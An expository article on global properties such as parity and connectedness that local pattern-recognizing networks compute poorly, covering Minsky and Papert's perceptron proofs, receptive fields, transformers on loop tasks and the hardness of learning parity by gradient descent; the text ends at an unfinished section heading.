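# Global properties that local pattern-recognizing networks compute poorly

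## What makes a property global, and three ways a network can fail at it

A property of an input is global if no bounded part of the input is enough to determine it. Two examples are whether a drawing is all one connected piece and whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Most neural networks that recognize patterns work by combining evidence from small parts of the input. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the earliest of these networks and raised the question of which global properties they can compute this way. Researchers now ask the same question about image classifiers, Go programs and language models.

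### One loop or two

Two drawings each have 24 dots scattered around a circle, with 24 straight lines between them. In the first, the lines form a single closed loop through all the dots. In the second, they form two separate loops of 12 dots each. The dots of both loops are mixed around the circle, so the loops cross many times, but a crossing does not count as a junction. Only the first drawing is connected, meaning that a pencil can follow the lines from any dot to any other.

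A small window shows much the same thing in either drawing: a dot with two lines, a stretch of line, a crossing. Two particular drawings will differ somewhere, but that difference doesn't help tell single loops from double ones, because over all drawings of the two kinds, any given set of 11 lines appears exactly as often among single loops as among double ones. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state the general version in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, which is that with 2n dots, no set of n − 1 lines carries any information about which kind of figure it came from. This holds only if the loops are closed. One open curve has two loose ends and two open curves have four, so a network could tell them apart by using small windows to count loose ends.

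In a local computation, each unit of a network uses only a small part of the input. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, distinguished two meanings of "small": few points, wherever they lie, or points within a short distance of one another. Convexity can be computed locally in the first sense. A figure fails to be convex exactly when it contains two points p and r but misses some point q on the straight line between them, so a procedure can test every triple of points independently and accept the figure if no triple fails. Each test uses only three points, though they may be far apart. Minsky and Papert proved that no such procedure can decide connectedness, even with more points per test, as long as that number is bounded.

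A property can depend on the whole input and still be easy to compute. The number of black points in an image is global by the definition above, since one unseen point can change it. But the total is a sum of local counts, so one person can count the left half and another the right, and many black points in one half already make a high total likely. To decide whether a figure has at least M points, Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, use one test per point, equal weights, and a threshold of M.

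Parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, offers no such partial evidence. If each point is equally likely to be black or white, someone who has checked all but one still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity, because the last point decides the answer. Two people who each see half the image can work out the parity of the whole by telling each other one word, "odd" or "even". One word is not enough to determine connectedness, because each half of the 24-dot drawing contains a few loose strands, and the two people must compare which ends belong to the same strand.

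Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) quantify this difference in *Chain-of-Sketch*. They cut an image into n patches and define its globality degree as the smallest number k of patches whose mutual information with the correct label reaches a chosen threshold α. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They expect the difficulty of learning to grow like nᵏ/α. With 200 patches and α fixed, this expression rises from 200/α at k = 1 to 64 trillion/α at k = 6. Under this measure, a label can depend on every patch and still count as local if a few patches carry enough information about it to reach α.

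Photographs are local in this sense, since one patch with a dog's ear makes "dog" much more likely. Lotfi and colleagues checked this by hiding patches at random during both training and testing. A network pretrained on a large collection of internet images still classified photographs well above chance with 90 percent of the patches hidden. On loop drawings with 12 dots, the same network learned nothing when they hid 30 percent or more of them.

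### Perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, the oldest of the networks relevant here, in 1957. His machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each pixel by a weight, and sorted the image into one of two classes by the sign of the sum. After every mistake, a simple rule corrected the weights. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) recount the theorem that soon followed: if some set of weights classifies all the images correctly, the rule makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a set. Minsky and Papert studied a more general version, which takes a single weighted sum of tests φ that may each depend on several points. For a figure X, this perceptron outputs yes when Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ, where α_φ is the weight of test φ and θ is a threshold.

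A convolutional network stacks many such rounds. Each unit in the bottom layer computes a weighted sum over a small square of the input, typically 3 by 3 points, and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit in the next layer does the same with a 3 by 3 square of units below it. All units in a layer share their weights, so the network responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs.

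A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it, and this field widens with every layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that when the squares shift by one point at a time, the field's width is the sum of (k − 1) over all layers, plus 1, where k is the side of the square. A stack of L layers with 3 by 3 squares therefore spans 2L + 1 points. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so nine layers let every point on the board influence a unit at the centre, but a unit on one edge needs 18 layers before a stone on the opposite edge can affect it.

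These are minimum depths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the middle of the field in a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. Following a winding path can also take more layers than spanning the board. If stones fill every other row of a Go board, and one extra stone joins each row to the next at alternating ends, they form a single chain of 199 stones. Eighteen layers are enough to span the board, but a network that followed the chain from stone to stone would need far more.

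Transformers, the networks behind current language models, remove the limit on distance. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are fragments of words or, in a vision transformer, square patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In its central operation, attention, a layer scores how well each token matches every token in the input, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the tokens' contents to the token. A small network then processes each token separately. The receptive field covers the whole input from the first layer on (in models that generate text, everything up to the current token), but each layer can still do only a limited amount of computation on it. To trace a loop, a transformer has to use the result of one round of attention in the next, by moving along the line or by joining short stretches into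 longer ones.

### Three kinds of failure

A property is expressible for a network design if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if training can find such a setting. A trained network has learned the property if it computes it on all inputs of interest. A wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these stages, and each kind of failure has a different remedy.

**Not expressible.** A perceptron whose tests each depend on a single point cannot decide whether exactly one of two points, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when each can be 0 or 1. It must answer yes when only one point is 1, so its weights and threshold must satisfy w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It must answer no when neither or both are 1, so 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But the first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ is not negative, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work, so training cannot help. Establishing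 this kind of failure requires a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights. Unsuccessful training runs cannot establish it, however many there are, and a single working set of weights would refute it.

**Expressible, but not found by training.** Abbe and colleagues point out that a transformer with enough layers can imitate any efficient algorithm, because an attention head can compute each logic gate in a circuit. Weights that distinguish one loop from two in the drawings therefore exist, but training may not find them. When Abbe and colleagues gave transformers the drawings' lines as text and asked whether two marked dots lay on the same loop, a model with 10 million parameters (adjustable weights) failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once the drawings had 14 dots or more. Lotfi and colleagues trained vision transformers of 22 to 632 million parameters on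 a million pictures for each of their tasks, and none of them beat guessing.

To show that a failure is of this kind, an experimenter must show that good weights exist and that training repeatedly fails to reach them. Lotfi and colleagues come close to showing both for one design. They trained the same networks to produce a picture with one loop coloured in as well as the answer, and the larger networks then learned the task with 24 dots. The extra output layer only draws the picture, so the weights that produced the correct answers would also have worked in the networks that stayed at chance.

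Evidence that a network cannot learn a property is always weaker than evidence that it can, since a longer run or a different training method might succeed. Theory can sometimes strengthen it. For a variant in which the dots form either one loop of 3n or three loops of n, Abbe and colleagues proved that a transformer of manageable size, starting from random weights, cannot learn to do usefully better than guessing through gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. The proof assumes an idealized form of training and does not extend to networks that receive intermediate targets.

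**A network can replace the global property with a shortcut**, so that training appears to succeed. Abbe and colleagues drew 24 random arrows among 24 points and asked a transformer whether a route led from one marked point to another. After about 2,000 training steps, it answered more than 80 percent of new cases correctly. They attribute much of that score to a cruder cue, the number of arrows at each point, since points with many arrows are more likely to have a route between them. A network that relies on this cue will go wrong when two well-connected points lie in separate parts of the graph, or when a single thin chain joins two points with few arrows. Such cases can be so rare in random test data that they barely affect the average score. The loop task excludes this cue by design, because every dot has exactly two lines whatever the answer.

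An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it contains the same regularities as the training data. The experimenter has to build inputs on which the suspected cue and the true property disagree, then check which one the network's answers match. Even a clear result doesn't identify the cause, because a network will also rely on the best available cue if it cannot express the property, or if it can but training fails to find the right weights. Retraining on the constructed inputs helps to separate these explanations. If the errors disappear on both those inputs and fresh variants, the original data were probably at fault. If they return in a slightly altered form, the network may have learned another shortcut, and a limit in what it can express or learn remains possible.

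### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, compete to control territory by taking turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. The University of Bristol's *Basic rules* defines a liberty as an empty point next to a stone, and a group as adjacent stones of one colour, which share their liberties. Points are adjacent only along the lines of the board, not diagonally. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones.

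A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. Three stones bent into an L have seven. Adding up the empty points beside each stone gives eight, because the point in the crook touches two stones and is counted twice. Counting a group's liberties therefore requires determining which stones are connected and counting each shared point only once.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses, in the simplest case a single point. A group with one such eye can still die. The opponent fills every liberty outside the eye and then plays in it, which takes the group's last liberty and captures it. Two separate eyes prevent this. A stone played in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, since the other eye remains open. The rule against suicide, which course notes from the University of Alberta adopt, forbids such a move. The British Go Association's *How to Play*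 describes a group with two or more eyes as permanently safe. The eyes may be far from the stones they protect, so the safety of a stone in one corner can depend on a point on the other side of the board.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial policies in Go* that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost more than 97 percent of its games to an opponent that encircles a ring of its stones. KataGo handles ordinary groups and liberties very well, so its misjudgement of a ring again raises the question Minsky and Papert asked about the perceptron, whether the fault lies in the network's design or in what it learned.

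## Parity and connectedness in Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons

Minsky and Papert's perceptron is a single threshold unit. The designer fixes its tests φ in advance, and training adjusts only the weights α_φ and the threshold θ. If the tests were unrestricted, there would be nothing to prove, because one test could compute the whole property and the unit could output its result. Minsky and Papert therefore use their two senses of "small" to define two restricted families. In order-limited perceptrons, each test depends on at most k points, and in diameter-limited perceptrons, each test stays within a region of fixed diameter D. A picture is a grid of small squares, each black or white, and |R| is the number of squares.

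The main proofs do not involve learning, and their conclusions hold for every choice of weights and for any number of tests.

### The order of a predicate

A predicate is a property that a figure either has or lacks. Its order is the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute it using tests of at most k points each. "At least M black points" has order 1. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is black", the exclusive or (XOR), has order 2. Tests of single points cannot compute it, but adding a test for "both are black" is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise.

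The predicate "exactly M black points" also has order 2, whatever the size of the picture. Minsky and Papert give each point the weight 2M − 1 and each pair of points the weight −2. A figure with m black points scores M² − (m − M)², which reaches M² only when m = M. Order 4 is enough to recognise the complete outline of a circle, because any three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it.

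A property of low order can still be hard to compute in practice. A 20 by 20 image contains about a billion sets of four pixels, and a perceptron of order 4 may need to test a large share of them. The thresholds are also sharp, so a little noise in the sum can make the answer wrong.

A mask is a test that gives 1 when every point in some chosen set is black, and 0 otherwise. Any test of k points is a weighted sum of masks of at most k points. For example, "x₁ is black and x₂ is white" equals x₁ − x₁x₂. To find the order of a predicate, we therefore need only consider masks, which simplifies the proofs.

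### Parity needs a test that covers every point

Suppose a perceptron with masks of at most K points decides whether the number of black points among n is odd. Shuffling the points does not change how many are black, so the perceptron must give the same answer on every shuffled copy of a figure. Its weighted sums for the n! shuffles are therefore either all above the threshold or all not above it, and the same is true of their average. A perceptron that uses this average as its sum also computes parity. Shuffling carries each mask onto every mask of the same size equally often, so in the averaged perceptron all masks of j points have the same weight β_j.

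A figure with m black points satisfies one mask of j points for every way of choosing j of those m points. Written C(m, j), this number is a polynomial of degree j in m. With the threshold moved to the left-hand side and absorbed into β₀, the averaged sum is

P(m) = β₀ + β₁m + β₂·C(m, 2) + … + β_K·C(m, K),

a polynomial of degree at most K. It must be positive at m = 1, 3, 5 and so on, and zero or negative at m = 0, 2, 4 and so on. Raising the threshold very slightly makes the even values strictly negative without disturbing the odd ones. P then changes sign between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n, which is n times in all. A polynomial that changes sign n times has at least n roots and so has degree at least n. Hence K ≥ n. No test can use more than n points, so the order of parity is exactly n.

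With two points, single-point tests make P a straight line in m. Parity requires P to be at or below zero at m = 0, above zero at m = 1, and at or below zero again at m = 2, which no straight line can do. Adding a mask on both points with weight −2 makes P a parabola with the values 0, 1, 0. With three points, the same parabola gives 3 − 6 = −3 at m = 3, where P should be positive. Adding a mask on all three points with weight 4 raises this to 1.

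The parity weights 1, −2, 4 keep doubling in size with each point added to the mask, and no other choice of weights avoids this growth. Minsky and Papert proved that if the sum has to reach 1 for odd figures and stay at or below 0 for even ones, the average weight of the masks with j points must be at least 2^(j−1) in size. For Rosenblatt's 400 photosensors, the largest weight would be about 10¹²⁰. A perceptron built only from masks also needs all 2ⁿ of them to compute the parity of n points.

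The size of the weights also affects learning. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights by small corrections, and Minsky and Papert estimated that a perceptron would have to be shown the all-black picture at least 2ⁿ times just to build up the largest weight. A perceptron with every mask can thus express parity but cannot learn it for a picture of any useful size. A perceptron with a single test that computes the parity of all n points avoids this problem. The theorem requires only that some test cover the whole picture, and it holds even if the machine already has tests that compute the parity of every smaller set of points.

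### Four figures that defeat every diameter-limited perceptron

For connectedness, the simplest proof concerns tests that each cover a small region. It needs four figures that differ only at their two ends. In one such set, each figure has three horizontal bars, one above another, each many times longer than the diameter D. At the left end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar (position 0) or the bottom bar (position 1). The right end has the same two options. X₁₀ is the figure with the left piece in position 1 and the right piece in position 0, and the other three are named the same way.

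If both pieces are in the same position, one bar stands alone and the figure is disconnected. If they are in different positions, the figure is a single bent line.

No test can reach both ends. The weighted sum therefore splits into a left part, which is L₀ or L₁ depending on the left piece, a right part, which is R₀ or R₁, and a remainder M that is the same for all four figures. To classify them correctly, the perceptron must satisfy four inequalities:

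| Figure | Connected? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| X₀₀ | no | L₀ + R₀ + M ≤ θ |
| X₁₀ | yes | L₁ + R₀ + M > θ |
| X₀₁ | yes | L₀ + R₁ + M > θ |
| X₁₁ | no | L₁ + R₁ + M ≤ θ |

The requirements for X₀₀ and X₁₀ differ only in the left part, so together they force L₁ > L₀. Replacing L₀ with L₁ in the requirement for X₀₁ therefore increases the sum, giving L₁ + R₁ + M > θ. This contradicts the requirement for X₁₁, so no weights satisfy all four requirements. Connectedness of these figures is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two ends, and the same contradiction shows that a thresholded weighted sum of single-point tests cannot compute XOR.

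The argument holds for any number of tests, however complicated each one is within its region, so it also applies to a convolutional network whose receptive fields are shorter than the bars and whose final step only adds up the evidence from all positions. It does not apply to a network whose receptive fields span the whole figure.

Minsky and Papert used the same reasoning to show that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot even recognise a picture with exactly one black point. Their four pictures are a blank one, one with a point at p, one with a point at a distant q, and one with both points. A perceptron of order 2 recognises a single point easily because it can test pairs of distant points. A diameter-limited perceptron can, however, recognise triangles. It counts corners and heavily penalises any local pattern, such as a loose end, that is not blank, solid black, a piece of line or a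 corner. The only remaining figures with at most three corners are triangles and the blank picture. Local evidence can therefore identify a global shape that has a distinctive set of parts, but connectedness has no such set.

### How fast the order of connectedness grows

Tests that each depend on at most k squares cannot determine whether a figure is connected if one failed test is enough to reject it, even when the squares in a test can be far apart. Minsky and Papert prove this with a figure made of two long bars with a row of more than k empty squares between them. Some test must reject this figure, since it is disconnected. That test misses at least one square in the row. Filling that square joins the bars, but the test still rejects the figure.

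This argument is not enough, because in a weighted vote other tests can outweigh the mistaken one. A small example shows why a perceptron of order 2 still fails. Suppose a figure has seven rows of four squares, with the four odd-numbered rows entirely black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the three rows in between contains at least one black square. Placing four, one and one black squares in those rows makes a connected figure, while placing three, three and none does not. Both placements have six black squares, six pairs of black squares within a row, and nine pairs in different rows. If a perceptron of order 2 is averaged over all ways of shuffling the squares within those rows and the rows among themselves, its score depends only on these three counts, so it gives both figures the same score.

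For the general theorem, Minsky and Papert use 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares, again with the odd-numbered rows black. Averaging a perceptron of order K over shuffles within each of the m open rows gives a polynomial Q of degree at most K in x₁, …, x_m, the numbers of black squares in those rows. Q must be positive exactly when every count is at least 1.

They then tie all the counts to a single variable t by setting x₁ = (t − 1)², x₂ = (t − 3)², and so on up to x_m = (t − 2m + 1)². As t takes the values 0, 1, 2, …, 2m, no count exceeds 4m², which is why the rows have that length. At each odd value of t, one of the counts is zero, so Q is zero or negative. At each even value, all the counts are at least 1, so Q is positive. Q therefore changes sign 2m times as a polynomial in t, but its degree in t is at most 2K, so K ≥ m.

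This picture has about 8m³ squares, so the order of connectedness is at least about half the cube root of |R|. The order grows without limit as pictures get larger, so no fixed k is enough. In a note added in proof, Minsky and Papert raise the lower bound to roughly |R|^(1/2) for pictures in the plane.

For pictures on a torus, where the left edge joins the right and the top joins the bottom, Minsky and Papert proved that connectedness has order at least |R|/12. This bound is proportional to the number of squares in the picture, |R|, and no order can grow faster than that. On a 100-by-100 torus, they point out, some tests must each depend on many hundreds of points, and calling such tests local no longer means much.

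The torus bound comes from parity. Minsky and Papert built a figure out of n two-position switches, so that the figure is in one piece or two depending on whether the number of switches in a given position is even or odd. A perceptron that computes connectedness would therefore also compute the parity of the switches, which requires a test that touches all n of them. Parity explains only part of the difficulty. If a machine adds its votes modulo 2, it can compute parity with single-point tests, but connectedness still has no bounded order.

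### The Euler number as the exception

A weighted sum of small local tests can compute one topological quantity, the Euler number, which is the number of a figure's connected pieces minus the number of its holes. On a square grid, it equals the number of black points, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of completely black 2 by 2 squares.

If a chain of stones on a Go board branches but never closes on itself, the number of stones minus the number of adjacent pairs is 1, because each stone after the first adds one adjacent pair. An extra pair that closes a loop lowers the difference by 1, which accounts for the hole. If the loop is only a 2 by 2 square, there is no hole, and the last term, which counts these squares, adds the 1 back.

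| Stones of one colour | Points | Adjacent pairs | Filled 2×2 squares | Total | Groups minus holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 8 around one point | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 |
| Full 3×3 block | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| 3×5 block with two one-point eyes | 13 | 14 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 2 |
| Ring of 8 and a lone stone elsewhere | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 |

A hole here is a region completely enclosed by adjacent stones, with no diagonal gaps. Four stones on the four sides of an empty point do not make a hole, because they touch only at their corners. The formula gives 4, one for each separate stone.

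Each test in this sum uses at most four points and fits in a 2 by 2 window, so both order-limited and diameter-limited perceptrons can compute the Euler number. In 1967, Minsky and Papert had already remarked that it was odd for a combination of connectedness and holes to have low order when neither did alone. *Perceptrons* also proves a converse: if a predicate depends only on the topology of the figure, and its order stays bounded as the picture grows, then it depends only on the Euler number.

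The application to Go follows from the formula but does not appear in the book. If all the stones of one colour form a single group, the number of loops in that group is 1 minus the total in the table. One layer of 2 by 2 tests followed by a sum over the board therefore counts the loops exactly, even if a loop runs all the way around the board and each test covers only a small part of it.

This stops working when several groups share the board, because the total then depends on both the number of groups and the number of holes. A ring with a lone stone elsewhere scores 1, the same as a solid block. Correcting the total would require the number of groups, which no vote of bounded order can compute, since that number would show whether there is only one group. Restricting the sum to a single group would require deciding which stones belong to it, which is the connectedness problem again.

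*Perceptrons* also shows that a perceptron of order 2 can decide whether a picture consists of exactly one complete horizontal line, but no bounded order is enough to decide whether a picture contains such a line among other things. Swapping black and white turns "some row is completely black" into "some row has no black square", which is the negation of "every row has at least one black square". No bounded order is enough to decide that condition, so none is enough to detect the line.

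The Euler number cannot distinguish the drawing of one loop from the drawing of two loops, the earlier example of a global property. Each drawing has 24 dots and 24 lines, so its Euler number, dots minus lines, is 0. The number of pieces minus the number of loops is likewise 0 in both, 1 − 1 in one and 2 − 2 in the other.

### A procedure that takes one step at a time

Parity and connectedness become easy for a machine whose next step can depend on an earlier result. To compute parity, the machine reads the points in turn and stores one bit recording whether the count so far is even or odd.

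Minsky and Papert describe a procedure for testing connectedness that stores only two positions in the picture. A reading position i moves through the squares in a fixed order. After i reaches the first piece of the figure, each later step from a white square onto a black one puts i on a boundary. A tracing position j then follows that boundary square by square. If j reaches a square that comes before i in the reading order, the boundary belongs to a piece that i has already reached, and reading resumes at i. This also happens when the boundary surrounds a hole. If j returns to i without reaching an earlier square, i is on a new piece, and the figure is disconnected.

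The procedure assumes that the figure has simple closed boundaries and does not touch the edge of the picture. It examines each boundary square at most three times. It needs little more than 2 log₂|R| bits of memory, about 40 bits for a picture of a million squares.

Each of these steps involves only one square and its neighbours, so it is as local as any of the perceptron's tests. But a perceptron evaluates all its tests independently and then adds up the results, so it cannot use the result of one test to choose where to look next. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is serial by nature. They had no general theory of which problems are serial in this way, and they presented the book as a start on one.

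### What the book did not prove

A threshold unit cannot compute XOR if it weighs its two inputs separately. The book is often said to have proved this of neural networks in general, but even a single perceptron in the book's sense can compute XOR, since it may include the test x₁x₂. So can a two-layer network in which one unit responds when at least one input is 1, another responds when both are, and the output subtracts the second response from the first. In 1967, two years before the book, Minsky and Papert published a version of this construction for the parity of any number of points.

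The misreading also affects newer accounts. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, writes that nobody has proposed solving XOR by adding coordinates instead of layers. But adding the coordinate x₁x₂ does this, because a flat plane can then separate the "yes" points from the "no" points.

Minsky and Papert offered mostly opinion about networks with more layers, but they did study machines built by the Italian physicist A. Gamba, in which the output unit combines the weighted outputs of other threshold units, each connected to all the points. They showed that this extra layer overcomes a weakness of the single unit. If a picture is divided into three regions A, B and C, the predicates "A has more black points than C" and "B has more black points than C" each have order 1, but the predicate that both hold has no bounded order.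 A Gamba machine computes it with two inner units and an output unit that requires both to respond.

Minsky and Papert were nevertheless "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties remained out of reach. A Gamba machine can express any property, including connectedness, if it has one inner unit for each figure to be accepted. But they conjectured that connectedness would require nearly as many inner units as there are possible closed curves in the picture. They had no proof, and explained that their averaging method fails once the inner units have adjustable weights of their own. Even if the conjecture is right, it concerns machines with a single inner layer, and a network with many layers can carry out steps in succession.

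In the book's last chapter, Minsky and Papert give their intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to many layers is "sterile", and they call confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Hardt and Recht note that researchers were already experimenting with multilayer perceptrons in the 1960s. The field lacked a dependable way to train them, however, and Olazaran (1993), in a sociological history of the controversy, treats training as the area where neural network research was lagging behind.

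Many readers took the theorems and the judgement together as a verdict on neural networks in general. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retells this reception as a version of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one building models of the mind from neural nets and the other from computer programs, compete for the money of Lord DARPA, who stands for the research agency of the US Defense Department. The second sister sends Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill the first, but they bring back a pig's heart instead of hers. Papert meant that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than readers believed. In his account, it exposed serious limits in one-layer perceptrons and misled readers by suggesting that such nets were the core of the neural approach.

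In his *Foreword* to a later reissue, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood that the research of the 1960s lacked, and that later neural network research may also lack. He finds this more useful than asking whether the book killed perceptron research, which he regards as the wrong question.

In 1988, Minsky and Papert themselves argued that the old difficulties remained. Researchers had by then begun to train inner layers with back-propagation, which calculates how each weight in the network affects the error. The expanded edition keeps the earlier text and adds a chapter that, according to the publisher's description on the book site Douban, reviews the work since 1972 and proposes research directions for connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. In that chapter, Minsky and Papert object that back-propagation is only an efficient way of computing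 a gradient and does not escape the usual limits of improving a solution by small steps. They also doubted that success on small examples showed much about large ones. They had already warned in the 1969 introduction that some limits appear only when a small model grows to a useful size, and parity, with its doubling weights, was one of their main examples.

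## Parity in multilayer networks, easy to build and hard to learn

A perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if one of its tests covers all n. Adding a hidden layer, a row of threshold units between the input and the output, gets around this limit with relatively few extra units. But training a network to compute parity often fails, even when the network has more than enough units.

### Four units for four bits

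A network can compute the parity of four bits with four hidden units that each receive the sum of the bits. The first unit responds with 1 if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, the third if at least three are, and the fourth if all four are. The output unit adds these responses with the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1.

| Ones in the input | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | Output |
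|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same pattern works for n bits with n hidden units and no output weight larger than 1. For Rosenblatt's 400 photosensors, 400 hidden units replace 2⁴⁰⁰ masks and weights of up to 10¹²⁰. Modern networks mostly use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) gives the corresponding construction for k bits. All k units receive the same sum with different offsets, so the output changes slope at each possible sum and zigzags between the two answers.

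These networks are small because a threshold unit can detect whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. An AND gate responds when all its inputs are 1 and an OR gate when at least one is, so they are threshold units with the highest and lowest possible thresholds. Circuits made only of AND and OR gates must be much larger to compute parity, even if each gate takes any number of inputs and the bits are also available in negated form.

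A layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate can compute parity. Each AND gate must check all n bits, because if it ignored one, flipping that bit would change the parity without changing the gate's output. Each gate therefore responds to only one input pattern, and the circuit needs a gate for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns with an odd number of ones. For 400 bits, that is about 10¹²⁰ gates.

Adding layers reduces the number of gates needed, but Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that no fixed number of layers brings it down to a polynomial in n. In 1986 Johan Håstad strengthened this to an exponential bound. He showed that for large n, a circuit with d layers needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where the positive constant c depends only on d. The proofs fix most of the input bits at random, which turns many gates of a small circuit into constants. Repeating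 this layer by layer leaves a circuit that ignores most of the remaining bits. Such a circuit can't compute parity, which still depends on every bit that hasn't been fixed.

Håstad's bound is close to the best possible. A three-layer network can compute the parity of 400 bits with about 21 million gates by splitting them into 20 blocks of 20 and taking the parity of the block parities. If the number of layers can grow with the input, a tree that combines bits two at a time computes the same parity in nine rounds, with about 400 XOR operations.

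### Why the gradient carries so little information

Good weights therefore exist, but gradient descent has to find them. It starts from random weights and follows the gradient, which is the slope of the error at the current weights. In the standard test, an experimenter secretly chooses a subset S of d input bits and labels each random input with the parity of the bits in S. The network has to learn which bits are in S as well as how to compute their parity.

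A network that uses all but one of the bits in S predicts the label no better than one that uses none of them, so learning has no gradual drop in error to follow toward the full set.

In the simplest case, training maximises the average product of the network's output and the label, written as +1 or −1. The gradient for a weight is then the average of the label times g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output on input x changes with that weight. This average is the correlation of g with the target parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of g with all 2^d parities of d bits add up to the average of g². A typical target accounts for only 1/2^d of this total. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is about 1/33,000 of the size of g, and separating it from sampling noise would take around a billion examples per step.

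Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that, for d-bit inputs and any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible target parities is at most G²/2^d, where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The bound also applies to deeper and wider networks. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, wide enough to express every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

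The training examples contain enough information to identify S. For three-bit inputs, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits in S and 0 for the others. If 110 has odd parity over S, 011 has odd parity and 111 has even parity, then, modulo 2, s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and S contains the first and third bits. The same procedure, Gaussian elimination, recovers S for d-bit inputs from little more than d examples.

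Gaussian elimination works on individual examples, while gradient descent on the average error uses only averages over examples. Michael Kearns formalized this difference in 1998 with statistical-query algorithms, which can obtain the approximate average of any function of the input and label but have no access to individual examples. He proved that every such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn at least one parity function.

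In Kearns's theorem, an adversary chooses the errors, and the result concerns the hardest parity for each algorithm. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, used random noise and a typical target. They defined the cross-predictability of a collection of functions as the average squared correlation, on random inputs, between two functions drawn at random from it. For parities on n bits, this is the chance of drawing the same one twice, 1/2ⁿ. They proved that for large n, gradient descent with Gaussian noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) cannot beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, given a network of polynomial size and mild limits on the step size.

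At 30 bits, 2^(n/10) is only 8 steps, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows but does not explain the stall that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed. Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 random pictures of 13 by 13 squares, with each square black with probability one half. The network learned to label the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 pictures.

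Their theorem depends on the noise. Abbe and Sandon argue that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, can learn parity if it runs exactly and the designer chooses the starting weights carefully. A network can recover an example from its gradient, so it can store examples in its weights and perform elimination on them. Such a network is in effect an elimination program, and designing it requires already knowing the method. Still, it shows that the failure depends on ordinary starting weights and on noise or averaging, and that following gradients does not by itself prevent a network from learning parity.

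Gradient descent may fail to learn parities even without bad local minima, another suspected cause of the failure. At such a minimum, every small change to the weights increases the error, although better weights exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) argues that a favourable error surface does not make parities learnable in polynomially many gradient descent steps. The argument covers ReLU networks whose width is proportional to n, but not stochastic gradient methods. It guarantees only that some hard target exists, so most targets could still be easy.

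A better algorithm can learn parity efficiently, but this is not true of every function that a network with one hidden layer can express. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of intersections of many half-spaces, which no efficient algorithm can learn on arbitrary data if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe.

### When the subset is no secret

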